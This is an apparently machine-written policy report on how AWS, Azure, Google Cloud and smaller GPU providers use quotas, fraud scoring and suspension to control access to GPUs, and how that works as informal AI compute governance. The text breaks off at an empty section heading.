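# GPU quotas and abuse controls at cloud providers as informal compute governance

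## What cloud GPU controls are and what counts as illicit compute

Cloud GPU controls are the rules and checks cloud providers use to decide who may rent graphics processing units (GPUs), how many a customer may run at once, and when to cut a customer off. GPUs were first designed to render images, but developers now also use them to train and run AI models because they do many simple calculations in parallel. Organisations that do not own enough GPUs rent them from a hyperscaler, one of the largest general cloud providers (in this report, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud), or from a neocloud, a newer company whose main business is renting GPUs. Both sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies basic computing, storage and networking, and customers run their own software on it.

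Cloud providers use GPU quotas and abuse controls largely to avoid unpaid bills and to ration scarce machines. These controls also affect whether a thief, or a company under export restrictions, can get computing power. AI policy researchers have written a good deal about how governments might steer AI by controlling access to computing, but a new cloud customer usually faces the provider's controls well before any regulator's.

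### From sign-up to bill

The AWS customer agreement, last updated in June 2026, requires anyone opening an account to have a valid email address, a valid form of payment and the legal capacity to sign a contract. AWS then gives the account default quotas, which limit how much of a given resource, such as GPU machines of one type in one region, it may run at once. Attempts to run more fail, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas* (EC2 is its service for renting virtual machines, which it calls instances).

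AWS measures GPU quotas in vCPUs (virtual processor cores) rather than in GPUs. AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* gives the example of a small GPU machine that uses 4 vCPUs. A customer with a quota of 8 can run two of them and needs a quota of 12 to run a third. A larger machine on the same page uses 192 vCPUs, so a customer with a quota of 64 for that family cannot start one. Each quota covers a single region, so a customer who wants more machines in two regions has to file two requests.

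A launch can also fail because the provider doesn't have enough hardware available. Microsoft's *Check vCPU quotas* distinguishes quota, which is permission to deploy a certain number of vCPUs or machines, from capacity, which is the hardware available in the chosen location. Azure checks the two separately, so a customer with ample quota can still be unable to launch a machine. AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance launch issues* lists a different error for each case, "InstanceLimitExceeded" for quota and "InsufficientInstanceCapacity" for capacity. Customers can resolve the first by requesting a higher limit. For the second, AWS suggests waiting a few minutes, asking for fewer machines or trying another type.

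A shortage stops honest and dishonest customers alike from launching GPU instances, so a failed launch is weak evidence that any control has worked. Quota decisions can also depend on supply. Google Cloud's criteria for reviewing requests for more quota include both the availability of resources and how long the customer has used the service. A refusal may therefore reflect scarcity, distrust or both, and the customer cannot be sure which.

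A running machine incurs charges that the customer normally pays later. AWS bills monthly. For many customers who sign up online, Google Cloud charges the card on the first of each month and also whenever the balance reaches a threshold, according to *Find out your Cloud Billing account type and charging cycle*. The threshold might start at $100 and rises as the customer pays. Google warns that the charge can exceed the threshold if costs build up very quickly, because its billing systems lag behind usage.

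A cloud provider that bills in arrears is in effect lending to its customers. If a customer runs *n* machines at *p* dollars an hour each for *t* hours before the provider stops them, the provider has extended credit of *n* × *p* × *t*. At an illustrative $30 an hour each, eight machines cost $240 an hour, pass a $100 threshold in 25 minutes, and reach $5,760 in a day. Over a 30-day billing month, they would cost $172,800. GPUs increase the provider's potential loss more than ordinary servers do because *p* is much higher and a script can start all the machines within minutes.

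Charging more often shortens *t*. Gcore, a smaller cloud company, meters some pay-as-you-go customers about every five minutes and charges them each time they owe 4 euros or dollars, according to its *Billing overview*. Frequent charging does not remove the risk, because a charge to a stolen card can go through and the real cardholder may dispute it weeks later, after the computing has been used.

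Who bears the loss depends on whose account was used. The AWS agreement makes a customer responsible for all activity in its account, authorised or not, unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement. If an intruder runs up a bill in a real company's account, AWS can therefore charge the company. The provider is most at risk of losing money itself when the account holder is fictitious or insolvent.

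### The four controls

Four controls limit this exposure: the quota itself, the review of requests to raise it, payment fraud scoring, and suspension.

A quota caps *n*, the number of machines. Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas and limits for resources with Azure Machine Learning* lists two purposes for quotas, preventing "budget overruns due to fraud" and respecting capacity limits, and describes a quota as "a credit limit on Azure resources, not a capacity guarantee". The page doesn't specify whether the budget is Microsoft's or the customer's, but a quota protects both. Microsoft's *Automating quota management with Azure Quota REST API* also compares quotas to credit card limits. Google's stated reasons are fairness among users and protection against overload, with no mention of fraud. But Google may set lower quotas for free-trial accounts and may ask for payment in advance before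 raising a limit, roughly as a lender would with an unfamiliar borrower.

The second control is the review of quota increase requests, which lets established customers grow without giving everyone the same higher quota. At Google, software decides most requests. Staff review some of the rest and can consider a customer's circumstances. Google does not disclose the criteria for automated review, partly to stop people from gaming them. The AWS request form has a field for the customer's use case, so a provider may also learn from a request what the computing is for.

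Payment fraud scoring uses data on the card, device, identity and behaviour to estimate how likely an account is to be fraudulent or fail to pay. It is meant to catch customers whose card works at first but whose later payments fail. Unlike a low quota, which applies to every new customer, a fraud score is meant to distinguish risky new customers from the rest. Some of the consequences are written into contracts. For example, AWS reserves the right to bill more often than monthly if it reasonably suspects that an account is fraudulent or at risk of non-payment.

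Suspension is the last control, and it cuts *t* short. Its grounds also extend furthest beyond money. AWS may suspend a customer immediately upon notice for unpaid bills, suspected fraud, or a material breach of the agreement, or if the customer's use poses a security risk to a third party, could harm AWS's systems or other customers, or could expose AWS to liability. The agreement forbids using the services in a way intended to avoid fees or exceed quotas. If someone opens ten accounts to collect ten starting quotas, AWS can therefore suspend all ten, provided it can link them.

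### Three kinds of illicit compute

"Illicit compute" can mean computing that someone steals or never pays for, computing that a customer uses for a forbidden purpose, or computing that a provider supplies to someone the law bars from having it. The controls do not affect all three equally.

Cryptojacking, the mining of cryptocurrency on computing that someone else pays for, is the standard example of theft. In a 2023 analysis of attacks on its cloud customers, Microsoft explained that mining on rented machines loses money for anyone who pays the rent, so miners have to avoid paying. They can abuse free trials, which Microsoft thought the provider might be able to detect, or use stolen credentials to hijack a legitimate customer's account, which is harder to spot because the activity looks like the customer's own. A low quota limits the damage from free-trial abuse, but a hijacker starts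 with whatever quota the victim already has, and Microsoft saw cases in which the resulting fees passed $300,000. Microsoft noted that asking for more quota is still risky for a hijacker because someone may look at the request.

A hypothetical AWS customer illustrates the use of compute for a forbidden purpose. A small company has paid its bills promptly for two years and has an approved quota of twenty GPU machines. An employee starts using them at night to crack passwords from a stolen database. The company stays within its quota, files no request and pays in full, so it triggers none of the first three controls. AWS could suspend the account as a security risk to third parties if it discovered the cracking, but its terms limit how it can find out. It undertakes not to access customers' content except as necessary to maintain or provide its services or to comply with the law. A new customer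 who tried to do the same with a stolen card might never have got the twenty machines, but the controls would have stopped them because of the card, not the passwords.

The third kind involves customers who may be creditworthy. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, nevertheless used Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips remotely through AWS. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology, this came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. The account mentions no stolen card or unpaid invoice. Credit controls are designed to catch customers who won't pay, so they would probably miss a customer like this.

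Whether that rental was illicit depends on its date. The chip restrictions covered physical sales but not remote use, a gap that commentators called a loophole. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that the US Commerce Department moved to close the gap in November 2026. The measure is an interim rule that applies to certain countries, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Shenzhen case predates the rule and is better described as access that the chip controls failed to prevent than as a proven violation. The date matters much less for theft, since mining in a hijacked account was already stealing before the rule.

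A single account can involve more than one kind of illicit compute. A restricted company that signs up under a false identity adds fraud to its legal problem, so fraud checks may detect it.

### Governance without a regulatory aim

Compute governance means steering how AI is developed or used by controlling, monitoring or setting conditions on access to computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the usual case for it. AI chips are physical objects that a government can detect, count and withhold, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. A few firms also dominate chip production. Control over chips can therefore help policymakers see who is building what, influence how resources are allocated, and enforce rules.

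Governments have used compute thresholds, which are amounts of computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) pose systemic risk, and puts extra duties on their developers. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but a later order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that both thresholds relied on figures that developers reported about themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. A cloud quota is cruder than a threshold, since it limits how many machines run at once and ignores how much computation they do in total. But it doesn't depend on honest reporting, because the provider's software blocks any machine that would exceed the limit.

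Cloud providers already have many of the tools and records a regulator would want. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that they serve as intermediaries for AI regulation by securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules, with know-your-customer identity checks as one element. It rated cutting off individual accounts as highly feasible because providers do so routinely. Ansari classes providers' billing and usage records as a monitoring tool that regulators could use today, in part because providers already collect this data for billing and fraud detection. But each provider's records cover only its own customers, and none cover machines that a company runs on its own premises.

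"De facto" compute governance here means private rules that have an unintended regulatory effect. For example, a provider that refuses an unknown customer a hundred GPUs because it distrusts their payment card also prevents them from training a large model there for the time being. Heim and colleagues discuss a more deliberate form of self-regulation, in which providers write AI safety conditions into their terms of service and enforce them. The boundary between the two is blurred, because suspension clauses protect third parties as well as revenue, and the law already obliges providers to act on some content, such as child sexual abuse material. However, the regulatory effect of quotas and fraud scores is clearly unintended.

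This accidental system is strictest with small and new customers, whereas policy proposals target the largest. Heim and colleagues want to oversee a small number of companies whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and to leave individuals and small firms alone. Sastry and colleagues also recommend excluding small-scale computing, and ask for procedural safeguards around any control. Cloud providers loosen their limits as a customer spends and pays, and can turn people down without showing them the criteria. This is sensible credit policy, but it seems likely to be better at stopping dangerous or unlawful computing by people with little money and no track record than by wealthy, established organisations.

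Cloud providers' controls apply only to computing on their own services. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, concludes that oversight through providers is necessary but insufficient, because people can run models with freely downloadable weights outside the few large clouds.

No one has yet tested whether controls built to prevent unpaid bills stop more illicit compute than formal regulation does, or for which kinds of user. The evidence is lopsided because a successful fraud may end in an indictment with dates and dollar amounts, while a fraudster who meets a quota of zero and gives up leaves no public trace. Neither does an honest student who gives up for the same reason. Regulation also deters people unseen, since some customers never apply because they know the law forbids it. A tally of known cases would therefore understate what both systems prevent, and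 would miss most of the burden that commercial controls place on legitimate users.

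## How Amazon, Microsoft and Google decide which accounts get GPUs

Most new customers of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud cannot rent a GPU straight away, even with a valid payment card, because their GPU quota usually starts at zero and they have to request more. The three providers differ in the units they use to count quota, the permissions they require, and how much they tell applicants about how they decide.

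### Starting quotas

AWS sets a separate quota for each family of machines, including the P family of high-end GPU machines and the G family of smaller ones. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, lists a default of 0 vCPUs for both families and 5 for standard machines without GPUs. The edition for AWS's Chinese regions has the same figures, and customers elsewhere report similar limits. TU Delft, a Dutch university, warns its researchers that their G quota will be zero. In *New startups can't acquire cloud resources*, someone who works at a venture studio describes opening an AWS account and being unable to launch anything larger than 5 vCPUs.

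AWS's documented default GPU quotas for new accounts used to be higher. When AWS began counting quota in vCPUs in 2019, the defaults were 128 vCPUs for the P family and another 128 for the G family, according to the software company Cloudsoft. The P-family quota would cover one of AWS's eight-GPU A100 machines, which use 96 vCPUs. However, AWS warns that new or little-used accounts may get less than the default, so some customers probably had fewer than 128 vCPUs even then.

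Azure also counts vCPUs by region, but a new machine must fit within both the quota for its own family and a total for all machines in the region, according to Microsoft. Default quotas vary with the type of subscription, Azure's term for the billing unit that holds a customer's resources. In Bourne's (2022) thread, *GPU's "Not available on subscription" for pay-as-you-go*, a volunteer moderator wrote that the quota for Azure's GPU machines starts at 0 for every subscription. Singhal, who had startup credits, received a reply in October 2025 predicting a limit of 0 even for machines with the T4, an older and cheaper Nvidia GPU.

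Microsoft says free Azure trials are not eligible for quota increases, so a trial customer who wants a GPU has to upgrade to a paid plan first. In *Increased Quota Request*, a Microsoft moderator gave Kumar the same advice about A100 machines and said it also applied to student subscriptions.

Google Cloud sets quotas by the number of GPUs. Each project, which is a customer's grouping of resources, has a quota for each GPU model in each region. A global quota, "GPUs (all regions)", caps the project's total across all models and regions. Google Cloud gives no single default because quotas differ between projects and may rise as a customer uses the service more. Users who post about refusals report quotas of 0, in one case for the global total and in others for a single GPU model.

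Google's free trial provides $300 of credit for 90 days, but trial customers cannot add GPUs or request more quota. Even for paying customers, Google lists no standard quota for its newest Nvidia chips, from the H200 upwards. It lists quotas only for customers who sign a commitment and for preemptible machines, which are cheaper but which Google can take back at any time.

### A request for eight H100s

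Suppose a company with a paid AWS account and a quota of zero for P instances wants one p5.48xlarge, a machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and 192 vCPUs. It opens AWS's quota console, chooses a region, selects "Running On-Demand P instances" and requests 192 vCPUs. AWS advises applicants to include the machine types they plan to use when they describe their use case.

AWS usually approves smaller increases automatically and sends larger ones to its support staff, according to the Chinese edition of its *Requesting a quota increase*. *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management*, in AWS's main documentation, describes much the same division. Neither document specifies how large a request must be to need human review, but a jump from 0 to 192 vCPUs of high-end GPUs is probably large enough.

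Support staff may email the company to ask what the machine is for. *Requesting Quota Increase*, a guide for users of SkyPilot, a tool that runs jobs on several clouds, recommends answering these emails to improve the chance of approval. For the wait, *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant* (Jamison, 2026) gives 15 minutes to 48 hours for most requests, though it is a language model prompt published on AWS's website for startups, not AWS policy. SkyPilot's guide gives a few days, and the venture studio author spent weeks going back and forth with AWS.

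If AWS approves the request in full, the quota rises to 192 vCPUs and the company can launch its machine, provided the region has one free. All P machines share this quota, and AWS tells customers they can switch between types without a new request as long as they stay within the total. So instead of the H100 machine, the company could launch one with eight newer Blackwell GPUs, which also uses 192 vCPUs, or two with eight A100s each.

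AWS may also approve only part of the request. The company's options then depend on which machine sizes AWS sells. In 2025, AWS introduced the p5.4xlarge, which has one H100 and uses 16 vCPUs (*Amazon EC2 Single GPU P5 instances are now generally available*, 2025). Before that, a quota below 192 vCPUs was too small to run any H100. The table uses Jamison's vCPU counts.

| P quota granted | Most H100s the company can run at once | Can it run the eight-GPU H100 machine? |
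|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No |
| 16 | 1, in one small machine | No |
| 64 | 4, in four small machines | No |
| 96 | 6, in six small machines | No, but it can run one machine with eight A100s |
| 192 | 12, in twelve small machines | Yes |

The last row results from AWS measuring its quota in vCPUs. The large machine uses 24 vCPUs for each H100 and the small one uses only 16, so the same quota allows eight H100s in one large machine or twelve in separate small ones. GPUs in separate machines exchange data more slowly than GPUs in the same machine, so the twelve are less useful for training a large model but fine for running many small ones. AWS's quota is therefore only a rough limit on AI computing power.

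If AWS refuses, Jamison suggests asking for a smaller increase or sending support a business case. The prompt gives two causes of refusal, too little usage history and too large an increase. The company could also try to reserve GPUs for specific dates through AWS Capacity Blocks, which have their own quotas, so a refusal of one kind of quota doesn't automatically mean a refusal of the others.

On Azure, the company would select the ND_H100_v5 series and enter a number of vCPUs, and it might also need a higher regional total. According to *Adjusting Quota Limits for Azure GPU VMs*, a guide from the software vendor Workspot, Azure either approves the request on submission or prompts the customer to open a support ticket for a Microsoft agent. SkyPilot tells its users to expect to need a ticket for most GPU machines. If Microsoft has closed the whole region to the company's subscription, the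 company has to file a separate access request, which Microsoft's *Quota operations guide* warns has no guaranteed approval time.

On Google Cloud, the company would request a quota of eight H100s in one region and a global quota of at least eight GPUs. It would not need a separate vCPU quota, but the machine would not start without both GPU quotas. According to Google Cloud's *GPU quota*, which covers a type of machine with extra protection for data in use, Google emails its approval and the new quota should appear about 15 minutes later. If Google rejects the request, it might email the applicant instructions for reapplying.

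### What the providers disclose about their criteria

Google names more of its criteria than Amazon or Microsoft, but not all of them. When it refuses a request, it cites "service usage history". Its most explicit list is for a different limit, the number of projects a customer may create. On the request form for that limit, Google says it considers a customer's previous usage, history with Google Cloud, and "previous abuse penalties". Google Cloud's Trust & Safety team signs the confirmation.

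The project limit affects GPUs indirectly, because each project has its own quotas and a customer with many projects could collect many separate GPU allowances. Google therefore has reason to watch for abuse there. But the form does not prove that Google considers past penalties when someone asks for GPUs.

AWS asks for a use case but does not publish how much it affects the decision. Microsoft discloses that the type of subscription matters, but its staff have been inconsistent in telling customers how. In January 2026, a Microsoft moderator told Onyango, a customer with a startup subscription, that Microsoft first had to tag the subscription as a "GPU Startup". According to another reply in the same thread about two weeks later, startup subscriptions were already eligible and an ordinary quota request should be enough.

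None of this documentation specifies how many months of paid bills an applicant needs, how much spending counts as a usage history, or what share of requests succeed. It also doesn't describe any check on whether the stated purpose is true. An applicant can invent a research project, and some fraudsters have done so successfully. Because an AWS quota covers a whole family of machines, a customer can also switch to different machines in that family and use them for different work after approval, without asking again.

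A purpose field may still be useful because it gives reviewers something to question, and a false answer could later help show that the customer intended to deceive.

### Between 0 and 0

Customers' accounts of being refused GPUs are anecdotes, mostly from support forums. They show what a refusal looks like and which explanations customers receive, but not how often providers refuse, because people who get their GPUs in an hour have little reason to post.

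*Unable to increase GPU quota* describes a Google Cloud user who wanted one GPU to fine-tune a Korean text-to-speech model. The user had active billing and expected to spend about $35 to $140 a month. Google's console displayed "Enter a new quota value between 0 and 0", so the user could not request a GPU there. The user then tried Google's command-line tool and received an automatic rejection.

*How to increase Nvidia T4 CPUs quota for new paid users?* reports a longer version of the same message, which gave the account's usage history as the reason and suggested contacting Google's sales team. A forum user replied that Google's automated risk assessment usually looks for one or two fully paid monthly bills and for use of other services, but Google has not confirmed this in the thread. *Cloud Run GPU Quota Not Activated After 50+ Hours on Paid Account* (2026) contains another customer's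 complaint that the quota was still 0, and marked as not adjustable, two days after an upgrade from the free trial.

A long payment record does not always help. In *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, miend, an independent contractor, reported a long billing history with Google and no payment interruptions. The contractor requested the cheapest GPU available for a brief demonstration and was automatically denied. Google's sales team would not help because the project was personal, not an organisation's. The contractor had never had trouble raising quotas as part of larger teams. If this account is accurate, Google was weighing something other than payment history.

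*How can I get GPU quota?* describes a small company that had used AWS lightly for years and wanted one or two eight-GPU A100 machines through SageMaker, AWS's managed service for machine learning. After the company had waited for days, AWS usually said no and recommended working with an account manager. The writer, who worked for the company, also had access to multinationals' accounts, which had quota for thousands of GPUs in regions where the small company could not get quota for two machines.

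### Scarcity, accidental bills or abuse

The providers' own statements support three motives for quotas: sharing out scarce hardware, saving customers from accidental bills, and preventing fraud. If either of the first two is the main motive, the effect of quotas on illicit compute is more coincidental than it seems. It would also be less reliable, because a provider with plenty of spare GPUs could relax its quotas without getting better at detecting fraud.

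Scarcity explains some refusals. Users in *AWS limit increase denied* reported in 2022 that AWS had turned them down because of unprecedented demand for GPU machines. Google considers whether resources are available when it reviews a request. Its lack of a standard quota for the newest chips also fits a shortage, because commitments tell it in advance who will need them. The small company's complaint about multinationals is compatible with scarcity too, since a provider short of GPUs has good reason to keep them for its biggest customers.

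But scarcity does not explain very well which machines have quotas of zero. Users report zero quotas for Nvidia's T4, released in 2018, as well as for the latest chips. AWS also sets the default to zero for its F and X families, which offer reprogrammable chips and very large memories, respectively, rather than GPUs. These machines are expensive, like GPU machines, but they are not the ones most in demand for AI. This suggests that AWS cares about how quickly a new account could run up a bill.

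That concern could be for the customer's sake. Microsoft says quotas help protect customers from "inaccurately resourced deployments and mistaken consumption". TU Delft tells its researchers that AWS keeps default quotas low so that they don't spend more than they intend. In *Problem launching instance of EC2 server for GPU intensive applications*, a user who wanted to stream 3D graphics to clients reported that AWS support had declined a request because it could incur large fees.

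Preventing accidental charges is a good reason for a low default quota, but it hardly justifies refusing someone who knows the price and asks for one GPU. The Korean text-to-speech user had estimated the monthly cost and planned for the machine to shut down after an idle hour. A warning or a spending cap would have dealt with most of the remaining risk. Providers might still refuse because of credit risk, since they expect to absorb an accidental bill that a small customer can't pay.

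The evidence that concerns about fraud and abuse shape these decisions is at least as direct. Microsoft says in the same passage that quotas reduce its risk from "deceptive or inappropriate consumption" and from unexpected demand. Google bans cryptocurrency mining during free trials and says it may limit access during them to prevent abuse. It also keeps its review criteria secret, partly to prevent manipulation. That secrecy would matter less if Google were only checking whether a region had spare machines.

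A starting quota of zero rather than one also makes sense as a defence against fraud. The text-to-speech user's estimates imply a price of roughly $0.70 to $1.40 an hour, so a single cheap GPU left running for a 30-day month would cost about $500 to $1,000. A large provider could absorb that loss once, but someone who opened 500 accounts with a quota of one would have 500 GPUs. A starting quota of zero prevents this unless a reviewer or a program approves the accounts. No provider gives this as its reason.

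The evidence suggests that the risk of unpaid bills, including fraudulent ones, best explains why new accounts start with a GPU quota of zero and why account history counts in their favour. Scarcity probably accounts for many refusals of high-end chips. The motives are hard to separate in individual cases. In *Quota increase for A100/A10 GPUs in West US 3/East US 2*, a volunteer moderator told Vo Van Nam (2026), a researcher with sponsored credits, that the request was refused under an eligibility rule for such subscriptions, not because of a capacity problem in the usual sense. In the same reply, the moderator attributed the rule to high demand for GPU machines.

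AWS's change from a documented default of 128 vCPUs to zero is ambiguous in the same way, because both demand for AI hardware and the value of GPUs to thieves grew enormously after 2019. None of the reasons the providers give for their quotas concerns what a customer's AI model might be able to do.

### The cost of having no payment history

Legitimate new customers have complained about these limits for a decade. Jeremy Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches deep learning online. The day before a course began in December 2016, he protested in *Azure and AWS's 'GPU general availability' lies* (Howard, 2016) that new customers could not buy the GPU machines both companies had just announced as generally available. AWS showed them an "instance limit of 0" error only after they had completed the sign-up process, while Azure greyed out the machines in its menu.

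Howard accepted that the companies had to plan their capacity and protect themselves from fraudsters, but objected to the secrecy and inconsistency. Howard repeatedly had to explain the restriction to support staff who did not know about it. AWS turned down Howard's co-instructor, who had a doctorate in mathematics and had included a link to the course, yet on the same day it approved some students who had given no justification. Some students who had paid in full lost access midway through an earlier course.

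AWS soon arranged an almost frictionless sign-up for the course's participants, and Howard added his thanks to the post. The solution depended on an organiser with a large audience and a contact at AWS, which a student working alone would have lacked. TU Delft's researchers are also better placed than most, because university staff help them with quotas and deal with AWS when an increase costs money. The university says AWS usually handles requests in less than a working day.

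Startups face a related problem, because a new company has no payment history even if its founders have paid cloud bills for years. The venture studio author has had an AWS account since 2009, with higher quotas than they would ever need, but has to start over with each new company. The author recommends opening accounts early with several providers and requesting GPUs before a project needs them. This may help an honest startup, but a patient fraudster could do the same.

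AWS and Google raise some quotas automatically as usage grows, but this does little for an account with a GPU quota of zero. Google Cloud's quota adjuster typically adds 10 to 20 percent when usage approaches the limit, and it needs enough past usage to make a prediction. A customer who can't start a GPU machine can't build up GPU usage, so they can only build a record by using other services.

Promotional credits don't guarantee GPU quota either. The researcher Vo Van Nam had $9,000 of Azure credits for work on a language model for finance, but Azure's automated tool still rejected the requests. A Microsoft moderator advised asking explicitly for a manual review and citing the research. A Google customer complained in *$300 Free Trial is useless without GPU Quota* that the credit was close to expiring while the quota stayed at zero. Credits don't show that a customer will pay, and they may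 increase the provider's risk because they let someone use the machines without spending money.

Prepayment addresses the credit risk more directly. Google Cloud sometimes requires it and counts the money towards future charges. If unpaid bills were the only concern, providers could offer prepayment to everyone they now refuse. Google instead refused at least one paying customer over usage history and referred them to its sales team. Prepayment would not make more hardware available or reassure a provider that suspects the money comes from a stolen card.

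Referrals to sales work best for customers a salesperson wants. One of the AWS users refused in 2022 could not submit an inquiry, because the sales page signed customers out and the team answered only those who were signed in. Another reached the sales team without success. The contractor at Google knew of another route, through one of Google's partner firms, but did not want to take it. Google says customers don't need paid support to request quota, and AWS says quota requests don't receive priority support.

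Some people give up on GPUs or switch to another provider. The user who wanted to stream 3D graphics settled for an ordinary AWS machine without a GPU. One user whom AWS refused in 2022 recommended Paperspace, a smaller cloud that was cheaper and easier to set up. A determined abuser can also switch providers, so a refusal at AWS, Azure or Google prevents illicit computing only if the next provider also refuses or the abuser stops looking.

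## How smaller GPU clouds, marketplaces and resellers check customers

Someone who cannot get a GPU from AWS, Azure or Google Cloud can often rent one from a smaller provider on the same day. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave mainly sell large GPU clusters under long contracts. Self-service clouds such as RunPod, Lambda and Gcore let customers sign up online and rent one or two machines. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai rent out other people's machines.

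How much these companies ask of a new customer depends largely on how much credit they extend. The table compares four of them, using account documentation from CoreWeave, RunPod's *Billing overview*, Gcore's *Request quota increase* and Vast.ai's *Sign up and rent your first GPU*.

| Provider | What a new customer supplies | Starting limit | How the limit rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | An application that the sales team must approve | No published default | By support ticket, with no published waiting time |
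| RunPod | A card or cryptocurrency, and as little as $10 of credit | $80 of spending an hour | Automatically with account history, or sooner through support |
| Gcore (inference service) | A description of the use case | Zero | On request, in up to 15 minutes |
| Vast.ai | A verified email address and at least $5, by card or cryptocurrency | The prepaid balance | By adding credit |

### Clusters sold by contract

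CoreWeave's sales team approves each new organisation before its members can activate accounts. CoreWeave's *Quickstart Guide*, an older document, describes staff reviewing every application by hand, which could take up to three business days. Applicants entered card details only after approval, and some then faced a second review.

CoreWeave has good reason to be careful, because most customers pay monthly in arrears under its standard *Terms of Service*, dated 2022. CoreWeave charges invoices below $20,000 to a card and gives customers 15 days to pay larger ones by bank transfer. A customer who never meant to pay could therefore use GPUs for about 45 days before missing a payment. Eight machines at an illustrative $30 an hour each would cost $259,200 over that time.

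CoreWeave earned 96 percent of its 2024 revenue from contracts in which customers reserve capacity, typically for two to five years, and pay whether or not they use it, according to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1*. A company selling on those terms needs to know who its customer is and whether that customer will still be solvent in three years, which amounts to a fairly thorough identity check done for commercial reasons. The check reveals less about what the customer will compute, or on whose behalf.

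Crusoe, another neocloud, requires a contract for some types of chip but not others. According to Desai's *GPU Quota vs Capacity*, customers can rent Nvidia's L40S and one version of the A100 on demand, and can ask support for more quota if they need it. For the H100 and newer Nvidia chips, they have to negotiate a reservation with the sales team, whatever their quota. A fraudster with a stolen card and a plausible use case might therefore get an L40S from Crusoe, but not an H100.

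Scarcity also keeps unknown customers out. In August 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive described the company's near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity*). An applicant might fail to get a cluster because larger customers had already reserved it.

CoreWeave still sets quotas for the customers it accepts. It has a separate quota for each machine type in each zone, and another for machines it can take back at short notice. CoreWeave provides its GB200 and GB300 machines only in groups of 18, so a customer whose quota has room for only 17 more can't get any of them.

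The rules on use cover some activities unrelated to unpaid bills. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy*, last updated in 2021, bans hacking, concealing one's identity, and mining cryptocurrency without written permission. CoreWeave attached its acceptable use policy to its negotiated contract with Meta, so even a customer of that size has agreed to written limits on use. CoreWeave reserves the right to investigate suspected violations but accepts no obligation to do so.

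### Self-service clouds

RunPod's starting limit of $80 an hour is generous compared with the hyperscalers' usual GPU quota of zero. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour for each H100, a new customer could run 26. If each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its peak, the 26 would perform about 2.7 × 10^22 operations in 30 days and cost about $56,000. At that rate, reaching the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations would take about 30 years.

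The default limit therefore gives a new customer far too few GPUs to train a frontier model, but 26 H100s are plenty for adapting an existing model, cracking passwords or producing fake images in bulk.

RunPod says the limit protects customers from unexpected charges caused by misconfigured or runaway jobs. A prepaid balance already provides most of this protection, except for customers who turn on automatic payment, which can charge their card as often as once an hour. The limit also slows spending on stolen cards, though RunPod does not give this as a reason.

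Some self-service clouds limit how many GPUs a customer can use instead of how much they can spend. Parasail's *Quota Management* sets a default of four GPUs of any type. A new customer can therefore run four of the most powerful chips Parasail offers but cannot launch a model that needs eight.

Gcore's inference service, which runs trained models for customers, gives new accounts a GPU quota of zero. Customers request a number of A100, H100 or L40S GPUs and describe their use case, and Gcore processes the request within 15 minutes. Gcore's *Request a quota increase* gives a limit of two business days for quota requests on its general cloud services. Fifteen minutes is enough time to check a payment record or notice an obviously suspicious request, but hardly enough to confirm that a research project exists.

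Other providers take longer and ask for more information. In *Quotas*, Verda asks customers what they are building, what workload they expect and when. It usually responds within about one business day and explains any refusal or partial approval in a note.

According to Vultr's *How can I increase my account limits*, support staff review every request for higher limits by hand and consider the account's past usage, billing history and reputation. The request form asks for the organisation's size and intended use, and requires applicants to type their name to confirm that the information is accurate. None of this proves that the stated use is true. A short payment record is harder to fake than a stated use, because the applicant has to spend money and wait.

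DigitalOcean sets limits on its dedicated inference service that vary by account. It is unusually direct about the reason, which is "to protect our platform against bad actors". "Bad actors" could mean people who don't pay, people who use the machines for attacks, or both.

Lambda also restricts customers by location. In July 2025, it accepted users from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, every EU country except Romania, and 13 other places, including Taiwan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The list left out India and Brazil as well as China, so it did more than keep out Chinese customers. A location rule can stop a customer who would pass a credit check, but it works less well if the provider can't tell when someone lies about where they are.

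### Marketplaces

In Vast.ai's guide, a new customer verifies an email address, adds credit, searches for a machine by GPU type, number of GPUs and price, and clicks "Rent". The sign-up steps in the guide do not include a phone number, an identity document or company details. Vast.ai requires payment in advance, according to its *Billing* documentation.

Vast.ai rents out machines that belong to third parties. Nanos, Nishball and Patel complained in *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Vast.ai generally tells customers which country a machine is in but not who operates it. They were concerned about the customer's security. The machine's owner probably also has limited information about the customer, since Vast.ai handles the account and the payment. An owner who wanted to refuse certain customers would have to rely on Vast.ai to identify them.

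SF Compute, a marketplace where customers buy blocks of time on GPU machines, has a more formal process. Its *Terms of Service*, updated in November 2025, require each user to submit an application and complete onboarding. Customers must declare that they are not in an embargoed country, on a US list of restricted parties, or owned or controlled by anyone who is. They also promise not to mine cryptocurrency.

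These declarations could help SF Compute take action against a customer who lied, but its terms give no warranty about the "identity, character or conduct" of customers. The terms do allow the company to monitor customers' use and data to check compliance, which goes further than the AWS agreement.

### What prepayment removes

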